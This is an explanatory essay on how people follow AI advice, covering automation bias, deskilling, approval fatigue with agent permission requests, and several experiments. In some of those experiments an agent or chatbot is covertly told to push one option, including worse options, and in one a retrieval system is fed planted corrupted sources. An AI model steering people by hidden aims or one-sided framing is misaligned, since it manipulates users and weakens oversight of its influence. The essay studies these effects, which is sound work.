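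People without the chatbot got 54.2% of the questions wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the same mistakes people tend to make on these questions, so some who accepted a wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better guide to what the wrong advice changed. People answered 45.8% of questions correctly without the chatbot and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. If that whole drop came from the questions on which people consulted it, wrong advice replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in about 27% of those consultations. This effect is still large, but much smaller than the acceptance rate of 79.8% suggests.

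When the chatbot was set to be right, people answered 71.0% of questions correctly. Although it was wrong about half the time, people with access to it got about 51% right overall, several points more than people without it. They were also more confident (77.0% against 65.3%), and their confidence did not clearly fall as they received more wrong answers. Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more vulnerable to its mistakes, and people who did better on a short intelligence test were less vulnerable.

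### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people declined to answer. Declining can matter in an office, where an unsure official can ask for another document or pass the claim to a colleague. In July 2026, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro published *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which studied declining to answer in five experiments with 3,132 people.

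All participants got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film or the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. They could say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always answered these questions wrongly. The researchers chose such questions because following good advice is usually sensible, and they wanted to see how people respond to bad advice.

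In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using answers saved from the model beforehand. This time, those without AI declined 44% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 3%.

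The last three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The third experiment had 812 people. The fourth had 843, with a reminder of the payments before every question. In the fifth, with 853, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
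|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Among people not paid for accuracy, those with AI answered nearly every question but got only about a third as many right as those without it. They were also far more confident. In the third experiment, the only one that measured confidence, the average on a scale from 0 to 100 was 75.9 with AI and 29.6 without. Among people paid for accuracy, the averages were 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without.

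Payment made people consult the AI less, on an average of 4.9 of the six questions rather than 5.4 in the third experiment, and 4.5 rather than 5.3 in the fourth. In all three experiments, it also raised the share of correct answers among people with AI. It did much less to restore "I don't know" answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase these answers less among people with AI than among people without it, but they found no clear sign of that difference in any of the three experiments.

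Under the payment rule, participants lost nothing by saying "I don't know", and an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, paid participants with AI were right on 17% of questions and declined to answer 2%, so they were wrong on about 81%. That works out to an average loss of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for paid participants without AI.

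The stored answers are another clue to how much people copied. Each question had three, shown at random, and not all of them were wrong. One was that the turtle was green, which was on the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Another was that a football team's kit was white with dark blue trim, when the acceptable answer was just "white". Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored about 6% or 11%, depending on whether the researchers marked the kit answer correct. Unpaid people with AI scored between 7% and 11%, roughly what copying every answer would produce.

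Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But it could have looked reliable to the participants. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading chatbots, all three got the Italian comedy wrong but were often right about the other five films. Someone used to chatbots like these had some reason to expect a correct answer. The stronger evidence of a mistake is that people with AI answered more questions and still got fewer right, so some must have missed questions they would have got right without it.

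These results look very different from the usual finding that people move only a third of the way towards advice. This may be partly because people in the standard experiment commit to an answer before they see the adviser's. Here they could see the AI's answer first, and most of them knew little about the subject, so they had no answer of their own to defend.

### How often people are misled in ordinary use

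Both sets of experiments measure susceptibility, which is how likely people are to follow a machine when it is wrong. They don't show how often machines mislead people in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often people consult the machine and how often it is wrong:

share of decisions with wrong advice accepted = share with advice × share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice accepted

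In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, these shares were about 0.53, 0.5 and 0.8, so people accepted wrong advice on about 21% of all questions. If the chatbot had been wrong only 2% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the figure would have been 0.8%.

However, people may behave differently with a machine that is nearly always right. They may check less and accept an even larger share of its mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test advice that is usually correct. The type of mistake also matters. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the most tempting wrong answer available, and Marcoccia and colleagues asked about details that few people remember. An official who reads the payslips in the file has a better chance of noticing an error.

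Susceptibility to wrong advice matters even when the error rate is low. If the benefits software makes a recommendation on each of 50,000 claims a year and 2% are wrong, 1,000 claimants get a wrong recommendation. Officials who accept 80% of those will decide 800 claims wrongly, while officials who accept 40% will decide 400 wrongly. The office can't use its approval rate to work out the software's error rate or the share of wrong recommendations that officials accept. To measure these, it would have to take a sample of claims and have someone who hasn't seen the recommendations decide them again from the documents.

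## How an adviser's lean settles decisions that have no single right answer

Deciding a sample of claims a second time reveals the software's mistakes only if each claim has a right answer. Claims that depend on an income limit do, because the claimant's income is either above the limit or below it. But the benefits office may also run a hardship fund for families in "exceptional" need. Two careful officials can agree on every fact in a file and still disagree about whether the need is exceptional, because one gives more weight to the family's debts and the other to the relatives who could help.

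*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) calls a decision underdetermined when people who start from different assumptions can defend different answers with the same evidence. The usual measures of over-reliance don't work for such decisions because they need a known right answer.

An adviser has a lean if it consistently favours one defensible option. It can influence the outcome without making a false statement or a wrong calculation. One way is by framing the question. "Is this family worse off than most applicants?" will probably lead to more refusals than "Can this family pay next month's rent?" An adviser can also choose the options, so an official whose screen shows only "pay" and "refuse" may never think of a smaller payment. Or it can argue for one option and leave the other undefended.

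### An agent with a hidden lean

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* in October 2026. The paper describes the usual assumption that when professionals work with AI, the machine writes the code and offers advice, while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised experiment.

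The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies whether one thing causes another. Each played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative. Its members could pay for a farm advisory service, and about 40% had enrolled. The board wanted to know whether to subsidise the service and extend it to all farms, or discontinue it. Extending it would be worthwhile only if it raised productivity by about 3–4%. The analysts worked for around an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code.

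The board hadn't said what it meant by productivity, and the analysts had other choices to make before they could produce an estimate.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time | Compare levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
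| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |

Both options in each row are defensible, but they can give different answers. If the service raised yield per hectare by 5% and costs by 4%, it would pass the board's test on yield per hectare but fail on yield per unit of cost, which would rise by only about 1%. A Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), notes that each of the four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, as much as the board's whole threshold.

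The fifth decision was the recommendation itself. For each analyst and each of the five decisions, a coin flip set which side the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that side, not to alter the data, and to change its view if the data clearly supported the other side. The analysts did not know about these instructions. Because the leans were random, they were unrelated to the merits of the options or to what an analyst already believed. If analysts ended up on the agent's side much more than half the time, the agent must have influenced them.

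### How much the coin flips decided

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts followed the agent's lean 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. This means they chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

To roughly estimate the size of this effect, suppose the coin determined some choices and the analysts made the rest without regard to the agent. Half of those independent choices would still match the agent by chance. If the coin determined 72% of choices, chance matches among the other 28% would add 14 points, for a total match rate of 86%. On this reading, nearly three-quarters of the choices would have gone the other way if the coin had landed on its other side.

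Analysts also switched sides 60% of the time when the agent argued against a position they had already taken, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed with them. But KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, says that on 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position. It compares this to anchoring, in which the first figure mentioned in a discussion pulls later ones towards it. Neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

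The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points. If the lean had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.069), so the result missed the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The experiment was also less able to detect an effect on recommendations, because it included 50 of them compared with 200 analytical decisions.

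But the earlier leans probably influenced the recommendation anyway. On their own, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it as a test. The result makes sense, though, because an analyst whose estimate comes out at 1% has little reason to recommend extending the service, whatever the agent then argues.

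Few analysts acknowledged this influence afterwards. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, but when they explained them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick reports that nobody suspected the agent's views were assigned, and that analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

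It is easy to read too much into the 15% figure, because people asked to justify a statistical method normally give reasons for it and don't say who suggested it, just as few analysts would credit a textbook. Still, Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reasonably concludes from it that asking people how much they relied on AI won't fully reveal its influence. Something similar happens without AI. In an experiment described by the news site The Transmitter, researchers manipulated the listing prices shown to estate agents and to students. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it.

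### Better calculations, borrowed judgements

The same study contains good evidence for using the agent. Eleven other analysts chose to work without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

Those percentages correspond to about six of the 11 analysts and three of the 50. The 11 also chose to work alone, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and any organisation would want faster work with fewer mistakes. But having fewer mistakes also makes the lean harder to notice. A reviewer checking the code will find fewer errors, and none of them would show that the agent chose the measure of productivity. Turner makes the same point about data analysis in general, that the calculations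 can all be correct while the result depends on judgement calls the author barely considered.

The gain in quality may not hold for everyone. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did a company's data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. Everyone had the agent, so the study compares heavy with light delegation and doesn't contradict the finding that some AI help is better than none.

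The main limit on the 86% figure is that the researchers told the agent to take sides. An agent without such instructions might present both options or argue less firmly. The figure therefore measures how far analysts follow an agent that argues for one option, and they probably follow ordinary software less. The experiment also used only one task, with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. Someone with ten years' experience of measuring farm productivity might have had firmer views.

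The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing an analysis because it gives the result they want. The late registration is a concern for the finer results, but less so for a 72-point difference between randomly assigned groups.

### Persuasion or deference

An analyst who considers the argument for yield per hectare and finds it convincing is not deferring to the machine. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their analysts were convinced or just went along. The repeated arguments fit both explanations, because a person who went along without thinking would also need something to write in the "reasons" box. On 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. This is a better sign of deference, though some of them may have read the agent's reasons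 and silently agreed.

The agent influenced decisions by "making the case for only one option", in the researchers' words, and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. 新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind as calling the result a classic case of subliminal manipulation. That seems wrong, because the arguments were on the screen in plain words and the agent didn't misrepresent the data.

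One could argue that no harm was done, since colleagues persuade each other all the time, both options were defensible, and an analyst's own preference may be as arbitrary as a coin flip. This argument is hard to fault on the quality of the analysis, because the cooperative would have received a respectable report either way.

That argument is less convincing as a point about control. Whether a large farm should count for more than a small one is partly a question about whom the cooperative exists to serve, and the board would expect its analyst to think about that, or to ask. Here a coin flip settled the question in most cases. The analysts had reasons for what they chose, but the agent had largely determined which reasons they considered. A jury also hears one-sided advocates, but it hears one from each side and knows whom they represent. An analyst who has heard only one side still has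 formal authority over the report, but much of the actual control belongs to whatever set the agent's lean.

An analyst persuaded by the adviser understands the argument and might later change position on hearing a good reply to it, while one who simply deferred may have no view for a reply to change. Both would sign the same report, so the board can't tell from the document whether the analyst was persuaded or deferred.

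### Advisers that push a worse option

In each of the cooperative's choices, neither option was better than the other, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would follow an adviser's lean against their own interests. Testing that requires tasks in which researchers know the best option.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues reported such an experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the published results. The 233 participants considered financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones, such as buying a product that locks the buyer into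 a subscription or responding to a personal problem with avoidance or self-blame.

Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser and rated them again. One group's adviser was neutral, a second group's had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and a third group's had the same aim plus a set of established influence tactics. The two advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds of a person preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight. If one person in ten would otherwise have preferred it (odds of 1 to 9), the share would rise to 36–47%. The largest observed shifts were 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

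Most participants still called the two advisers with a hidden aim helpful. For financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% said so, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. For emotional decisions, the figures were 86.5% and 75.6%, compared with 87.2%. Some participants evidently sensed a problem, but a company that relied on satisfaction ratings to detect a harmful adviser could easily miss it. However, the participants were rating options in invented situations and had nothing at stake.

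Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, paid people more for better decisions. Their participants first chose how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund in each period, then picked one of two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged a lower commission on each purchase and the other a lower management fee on the final value:

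final value = (amount paid in each period − commission) × (1 − management fee) × growth of the index

The growth term is the same for both providers, so for any given payment one of them is better whatever the market does. Economists say it strictly dominates the other. Choosing the better provider takes a little arithmetic but no judgement about risk. Suppose provider A charges a commission of 1 and a management fee of 10%, and provider B charges 4 and 5%. Someone who pays in 40 each period keeps 39 × 0.90 = 35.1 with A and 36 × 0.95 = 34.2 with B, before growth, so A is better. Someone who pays in 100 keeps 89.1 with A and 91.2 with B, so B is better.

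Some participants chose a provider alone, while others could talk to a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, that promoted a provider picked at random. The share of people choosing the better provider rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 29.3 points when the chatbot promoted the dominated one. A chatbot that promoted each equally often would therefore leave investors slightly worse off on average than no chatbot. The University of Bayreuth (2026) took the finding to show that AI can give substantial support, but only when its advice is correct.

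In another version, the chatbot came from the investor's bank. Another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted provider. Investors learned of this incentive, but the chatbot influenced them just as much. Greubel and colleagues cite a similar finding by Salvi and colleagues that labelling products as sponsored did not significantly weaken the effect of a chatbot's promotion. So people can follow a biased adviser even when they have no reason to think it is neutral.

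Human advisers who earned a commission also moved people towards the promoted provider, but less than the bank's chatbot did. The chatbot raised the share of good choices by 9.9 percentage points more than the human advisers did when promoting the better provider, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. These advisers were ordinary participants, and the gap was smaller but still present in a smaller test with people who work as financial advisers.

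The reason the chatbot did better is less clear. The humans and the chatbot sent similar numbers of messages and used similar arguments, though the chatbot's replies were longer. When Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, the ratings accounted for a considerable share of the gap. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's side of those conversations and may rate its own style highly, so this explanation is tentative.

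An adviser can also mislead people through the evidence it selects. *The Illusion of Choice* tested a system that looks up documents before it answers. The researchers planted corrupted sources and told the system to reframe what it found. The accuracy of people's decisions fell by up to 50 percentage points, and that of AI agents deciding for users fell by up to 28. In principle, a person can catch all of these advisers by redoing the sum or finding another source, but a question like the farm weighting has no correct result to check against.

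### Many approvals from one model

In the cooperative experiment, each analyst's agent had random leans, so the leans would roughly cancel out across many analysts. Ordinary models' leans are much more uniform. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent repeatedly without assigning it a lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Five choices with two options each allow 32 combinations, so an agent choosing at random would produce any particular combination about 3% of the time.

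This affects how much agreement between experts is worth. If 50 analysts in separate offices reach the same conclusion, that is normally good evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on one person's preferences. If all 50 consulted the same model, it may depend on the model's. Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent judgements that a group of related ones amounts to:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

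Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's choices, which is 0 if the choices are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Suppose analysts would split evenly without the model, the model was equally likely to lean either way, and each analyst follows its lean 86% of the time. Then r is (0.86 − 0.14)², or about 0.52, and 50 analysts provide the equivalent of about two independent judgements.

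That is close to a worst case, because it assumes that a model's ordinary lean sways people as much as one the researchers deliberately strengthened. Even if analysts took the model's side only 60% of the time, r would be 0.04 and the 50 analysts would amount to about 17 independent ones. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn that if many teams use a model with the same default preferences, they could reach a false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

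Human experts share leans too, since they read the same textbooks, but their disagreements can be informative. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) draws on a project in which many research teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A later analysis found that researchers' own beliefs about the question explained much of the difference between the teams' results. These beliefs affected the results through technical choices, such as how to measure immigration and which survey years to include.

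When the study gave two AI coding agents an anti-immigration belief in their instructions, their average estimates moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Reassuringly, the agents did not skew the analysis to suit the user's politics. But the result also suggests that teams with opposing beliefs could give the work to the same agent and get almost the same answer. Readers would then see agreement, even though the human teams' results had shown that the answer depended on disputed choices.

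The same could happen with the hardship fund. If the software tends to treat nearby relatives as a reason to refuse, officials in ten towns may all refuse families with relatives nearby. Managers would probably take the matching decisions as a sign that the rule is clear and staff apply it fairly. If the appeals panel consults the same software, the panel's agreement with the first official is very weak evidence that the refusal was right.

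## Why people stop checking, and how they lose the skill to check

Most experiments on machine advice last about an hour, but an official may use the same software for years. In the first week, the official opens every set of payslips to check the software's figures. After six months in which the two nearly always match, checking feels like a waste of time. A few years later, the official may no longer remember how to average an irregular income, and could miss a wrong figure even when looking at it.

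### Where attention goes

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether an automated aid makes people less watchful. Students in simulated flights tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map, some with the aid and some without it. Those with the aid missed far more of the six events it didn't announce, although both groups had the same instruments and the events were easy to see for anyone who was looking.

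Students had to respond to a gauge or the map about once every 40 seconds, but they had to track the target with the joystick all the time. Looking at a gauge took some attention away from the target, so students whose aid announced nearly every event had a reason to stop looking. Yet according to Skitka's report to NASA, students with the aid tracked the target no better than the others and found the work just as hard.

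Afterwards, students rated how far the aid had let them "off-load" responsibility for the gauges and map. Those who gave higher ratings tended to have missed more unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44) and obeyed more wrong instructions (0.66). Because the ratings came after the errors, some students may have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) links the result to social loafing, the tendency of people to work less hard in a group than alone, by treating the computer as another member of the group.

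If so, adding a human colleague may not help much. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no clear difference in errors. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, as a real co-pilot has other duties. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor showing the word "Verify" on the screen made a clear difference. When the researchers explained the two typical errors in advance, students obeyed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 out of six, against 3.84 with ordinary training) but missed just as many unannounced events.

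*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research and attributes both complacency and automation bias largely to attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once, and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. People attend to the tasks that need them, and nothing prompts them to check the machine as long as it works. Both experts and novices do this, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. An official with a ringing phone and a full inbox may stop opening payslips for the same reason.

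Competing tasks can't explain every case, though. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a later review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias even in people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan. An official who has plenty of time and only one file to check can still skip the payslips.

### Not looking, and looking but giving way

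Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without looking at available contrary evidence, as when an official refuses a claim on the software's advice without opening the payslips. In the strong form, the person has seen the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway, as when the official opens the payslips, works out that the income is below the limit, and still refuses the claim on the software's advice.

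They regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as deference. Evidence counts as within reach only if someone competent in the job could find and understand it with reasonable effort. An official with 40 seconds for each file therefore shows neither form by skipping the payslips, and whoever set the workload is at fault.

As an example of the weak form, Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. Students made more errors when the system gave wrong advice than when it gave none, partly because they looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong.

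Their example of the strong form is a game in which players saw a partner's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate. Among players who had judged the partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated when they got no advice. When they got advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI, 44% went against their own judgement and cooperated. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no clear effect.

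It can be hard to tell which form occurred. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down, although the pilots later wrote that the warning alone was not enough to act on. They may not have looked at the other indicators, or they may have looked and still believed the display.

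One objection is that strong automation bias may not be a bias, because it is rational to follow a system that you have good reason to trust more than your own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's performance justifies, however unsure of themselves the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. The officer knows that the AI learned from data with few such applicants, but accepts its "high risk" label because it has usually been right.

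That reply works for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. It is less convincing for an official who knows only that two calculations disagree and that the software usually calculates better. Following the software may then be the right decision, even when the software turns out to be wrong.

### When skipping a check makes sense

Not checking can also be reasonable. A check pays for itself when:

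error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose a wrong refusal causes a $1,000 loss, a careful official catches 80% of the errors in the files they check, and reading the payslips takes $10 of working time. Checking is then worth the cost only if the software is wrong in more than 10 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 1.25% of claims. If it is wrong in 0.5%, the average check costs $10 and prevents $4 of loss, so any official who skips the payslips is making a sensible choice about that file.

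In a million claims, 5,000 errors would then go through. Checking every claim would catch 4,000 of these errors and prevent $4 million in losses, but it would cost $10 million. On these figures, the office as a whole would also be right not to check every claim, however unfair that is to the 5,000 claimants.

But the calculation assumes that every claim is equally likely to contain an error. Suppose one claim in 50 is complicated and the software gets 10% of those wrong. Those 20,000 claims would contain 2,000 of the 5,000 errors, and checking one of them would still cost $10 but would prevent an average loss of $80. An official who has stopped opening files altogether would miss these errors too.

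It also assumes that the person who does the checking is the one harmed by a mistake. In the benefits office, the claimant loses money when the official doesn't spend the time to catch an error. If a mistake leads at most to an awkward conversation for the official, who would pay perhaps $50 to avoid it, checking is worthwhile for the official only when the software is wrong in more than 25% of claims.

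The error rate may also change. If a software update raised it to 3%, each check would prevent $24 of loss on average and would clearly be worthwhile. But officials mostly learn the error rate by checking, so those who had stopped would have little way of knowing it had risen. Appeals would reveal some of the errors, but only if claimants realised the refusal was wrong and had the energy to fight it.

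Finally, an official who seldom checks may get worse at it. If the chance of catching an error fell from 80% to 30%, checking would be worth the time only when the software's error rate was above about 3.3%. It would then not be worth the time even after the bad update, so officials who stopped checking because the software was good would have a reason not to start again when it got worse.

### Experts who change a correct answer

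Specialists also let a machine overturn their correct judgements, though not very often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated again, this time with an AI's figure on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum one kind of genetic test needs.

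The experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 38 of them, or about 7%, an expert who had been right at first followed a wrong AI prediction and ended up on the wrong side of 25%. In another 29, a correct prediction moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. The 7% must have been higher among just the estimates where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, since only there could a wrong prediction mislead a correct expert.

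The AI still made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with ten seconds per image it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But the AI led experts across the 25% line in the wrong direction slightly more often than in the right one, and a hospital that tracked only the average error would not notice that.

There were 19 overturned judgements with the time limit and 19 without, but the estimates in those cases missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. More experienced people relied on the AI somewhat less. People who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so an expert's confidence in an assisted diagnosis is a poor sign of independent judgement.

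The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 cases may be ordinary variation. An expert who estimates 24% could easily say 27% two weeks later without any advice. Jovchevski and colleagues use the 38 cases as an example of strong automation bias, but this interpretation favors their theory a little too much, because few experts would remember their first estimate well enough to overrule it knowingly.

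### Approval fatigue

A pathologist makes one judgement for each image, but someone supervising an AI agent may have to approve dozens of small actions in an afternoon. Claude Code, for example, was built to ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

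Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. By itself, this is weak evidence that they have stopped checking, since most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some may have changed their minds about what they wanted, but the figure shows that the same people don't approve everything by reflex. A plan determines the agent's next stretch of work, so reading it is much more likely to be worth the effort than reading a permission request.

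The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if something went wrong, which probably made them less careful, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% is the best evidence of fatigue, but people who click quickly also get through more requests, so part of the fall may come from differences between the testers.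 Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, more than half would get through.

Many users had already decided that the requests weren't worth reading. By the company's count, 62% had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. The cost of checking explains why. Suppose reading a request carefully costs 50 cents of a developer's time and a bad command would do $100,000 of damage. For an alert supervisor with an 80% chance of catching a bad command, reading is worth the cost even if only one command in 160,000 is bad. For a tired supervisor with a 5% chance, it is worth the cost only if more than one in 10,000 is bad. The danger is that a tired supervisor can be right that the next request is hardly worth reading, even when it would be worth reading for someone alert.

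### The ironies of automation

Unlike fatigue, lost skill does not recover with rest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people slow and unreliable, but they leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest.

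The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and the system is most likely to fail in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than normal. The operator may also be unable to check the computer's decisions as they happen if the computer works faster than a person or uses more information than a person can handle.

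Bainbridge also saw that the problem might take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant usually knew it from running it by hand, but their successors would lack that knowledge. In the benefits office, an official who assessed claims for ten years before the software arrived can probably still spot an odd income figure, but a new colleague who has only ever approved recommendations may not know what a normal figure looks like.

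Operators get less practice as a system becomes more reliable, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. That investment could reduce the savings for an organisation that bought the system to spend less on staff. The paper relies mostly on general knowledge about skill and attention, and does not establish how quickly people lose a particular skill.

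### Losing a skill and never gaining one

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using an AI system for spotting growths. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After that, they used the system for some examinations and not for others.

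The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They compared the rate for examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

| Period | Examinations | Found an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived, without AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
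| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, doctors found adenomas in six percentage points fewer examinations than they had before they started using it. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large. If the AI caused the drop, getting used to its help made doctors with long experience worse at finding growths on their own within a few months.

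Several objections make that less certain. The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible. For example, the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find less. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

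The last row of the table is also odd, because the adenoma detection rate with AI was lower than the rate without it a few months earlier. Earlier trials generally found that such systems help doctors find more adenomas. The doctors' own contribution may have fallen so far that the AI couldn't make up for it, but it seems at least as likely that something else lowered detection in all examinations in the later period.

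Even if the AI was responsible, three months seems a short time for doctors to lose an ability built up over thousands of examinations. They may have kept the ability but searched the screen less carefully because they were used to the system pointing things out. The adenoma is missed either way, but the cause affects the remedy, since a habit of attention should be easier to restore than a lost skill.

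A randomised trial by Anthropic avoids most of these problems, but it studied people learning a skill rather than losing one. The researchers gave 52 mostly junior software developers two short programming tasks that needed a code library called Trio, which none of them knew. Only half could use an AI assistant, which could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which they had known was coming.

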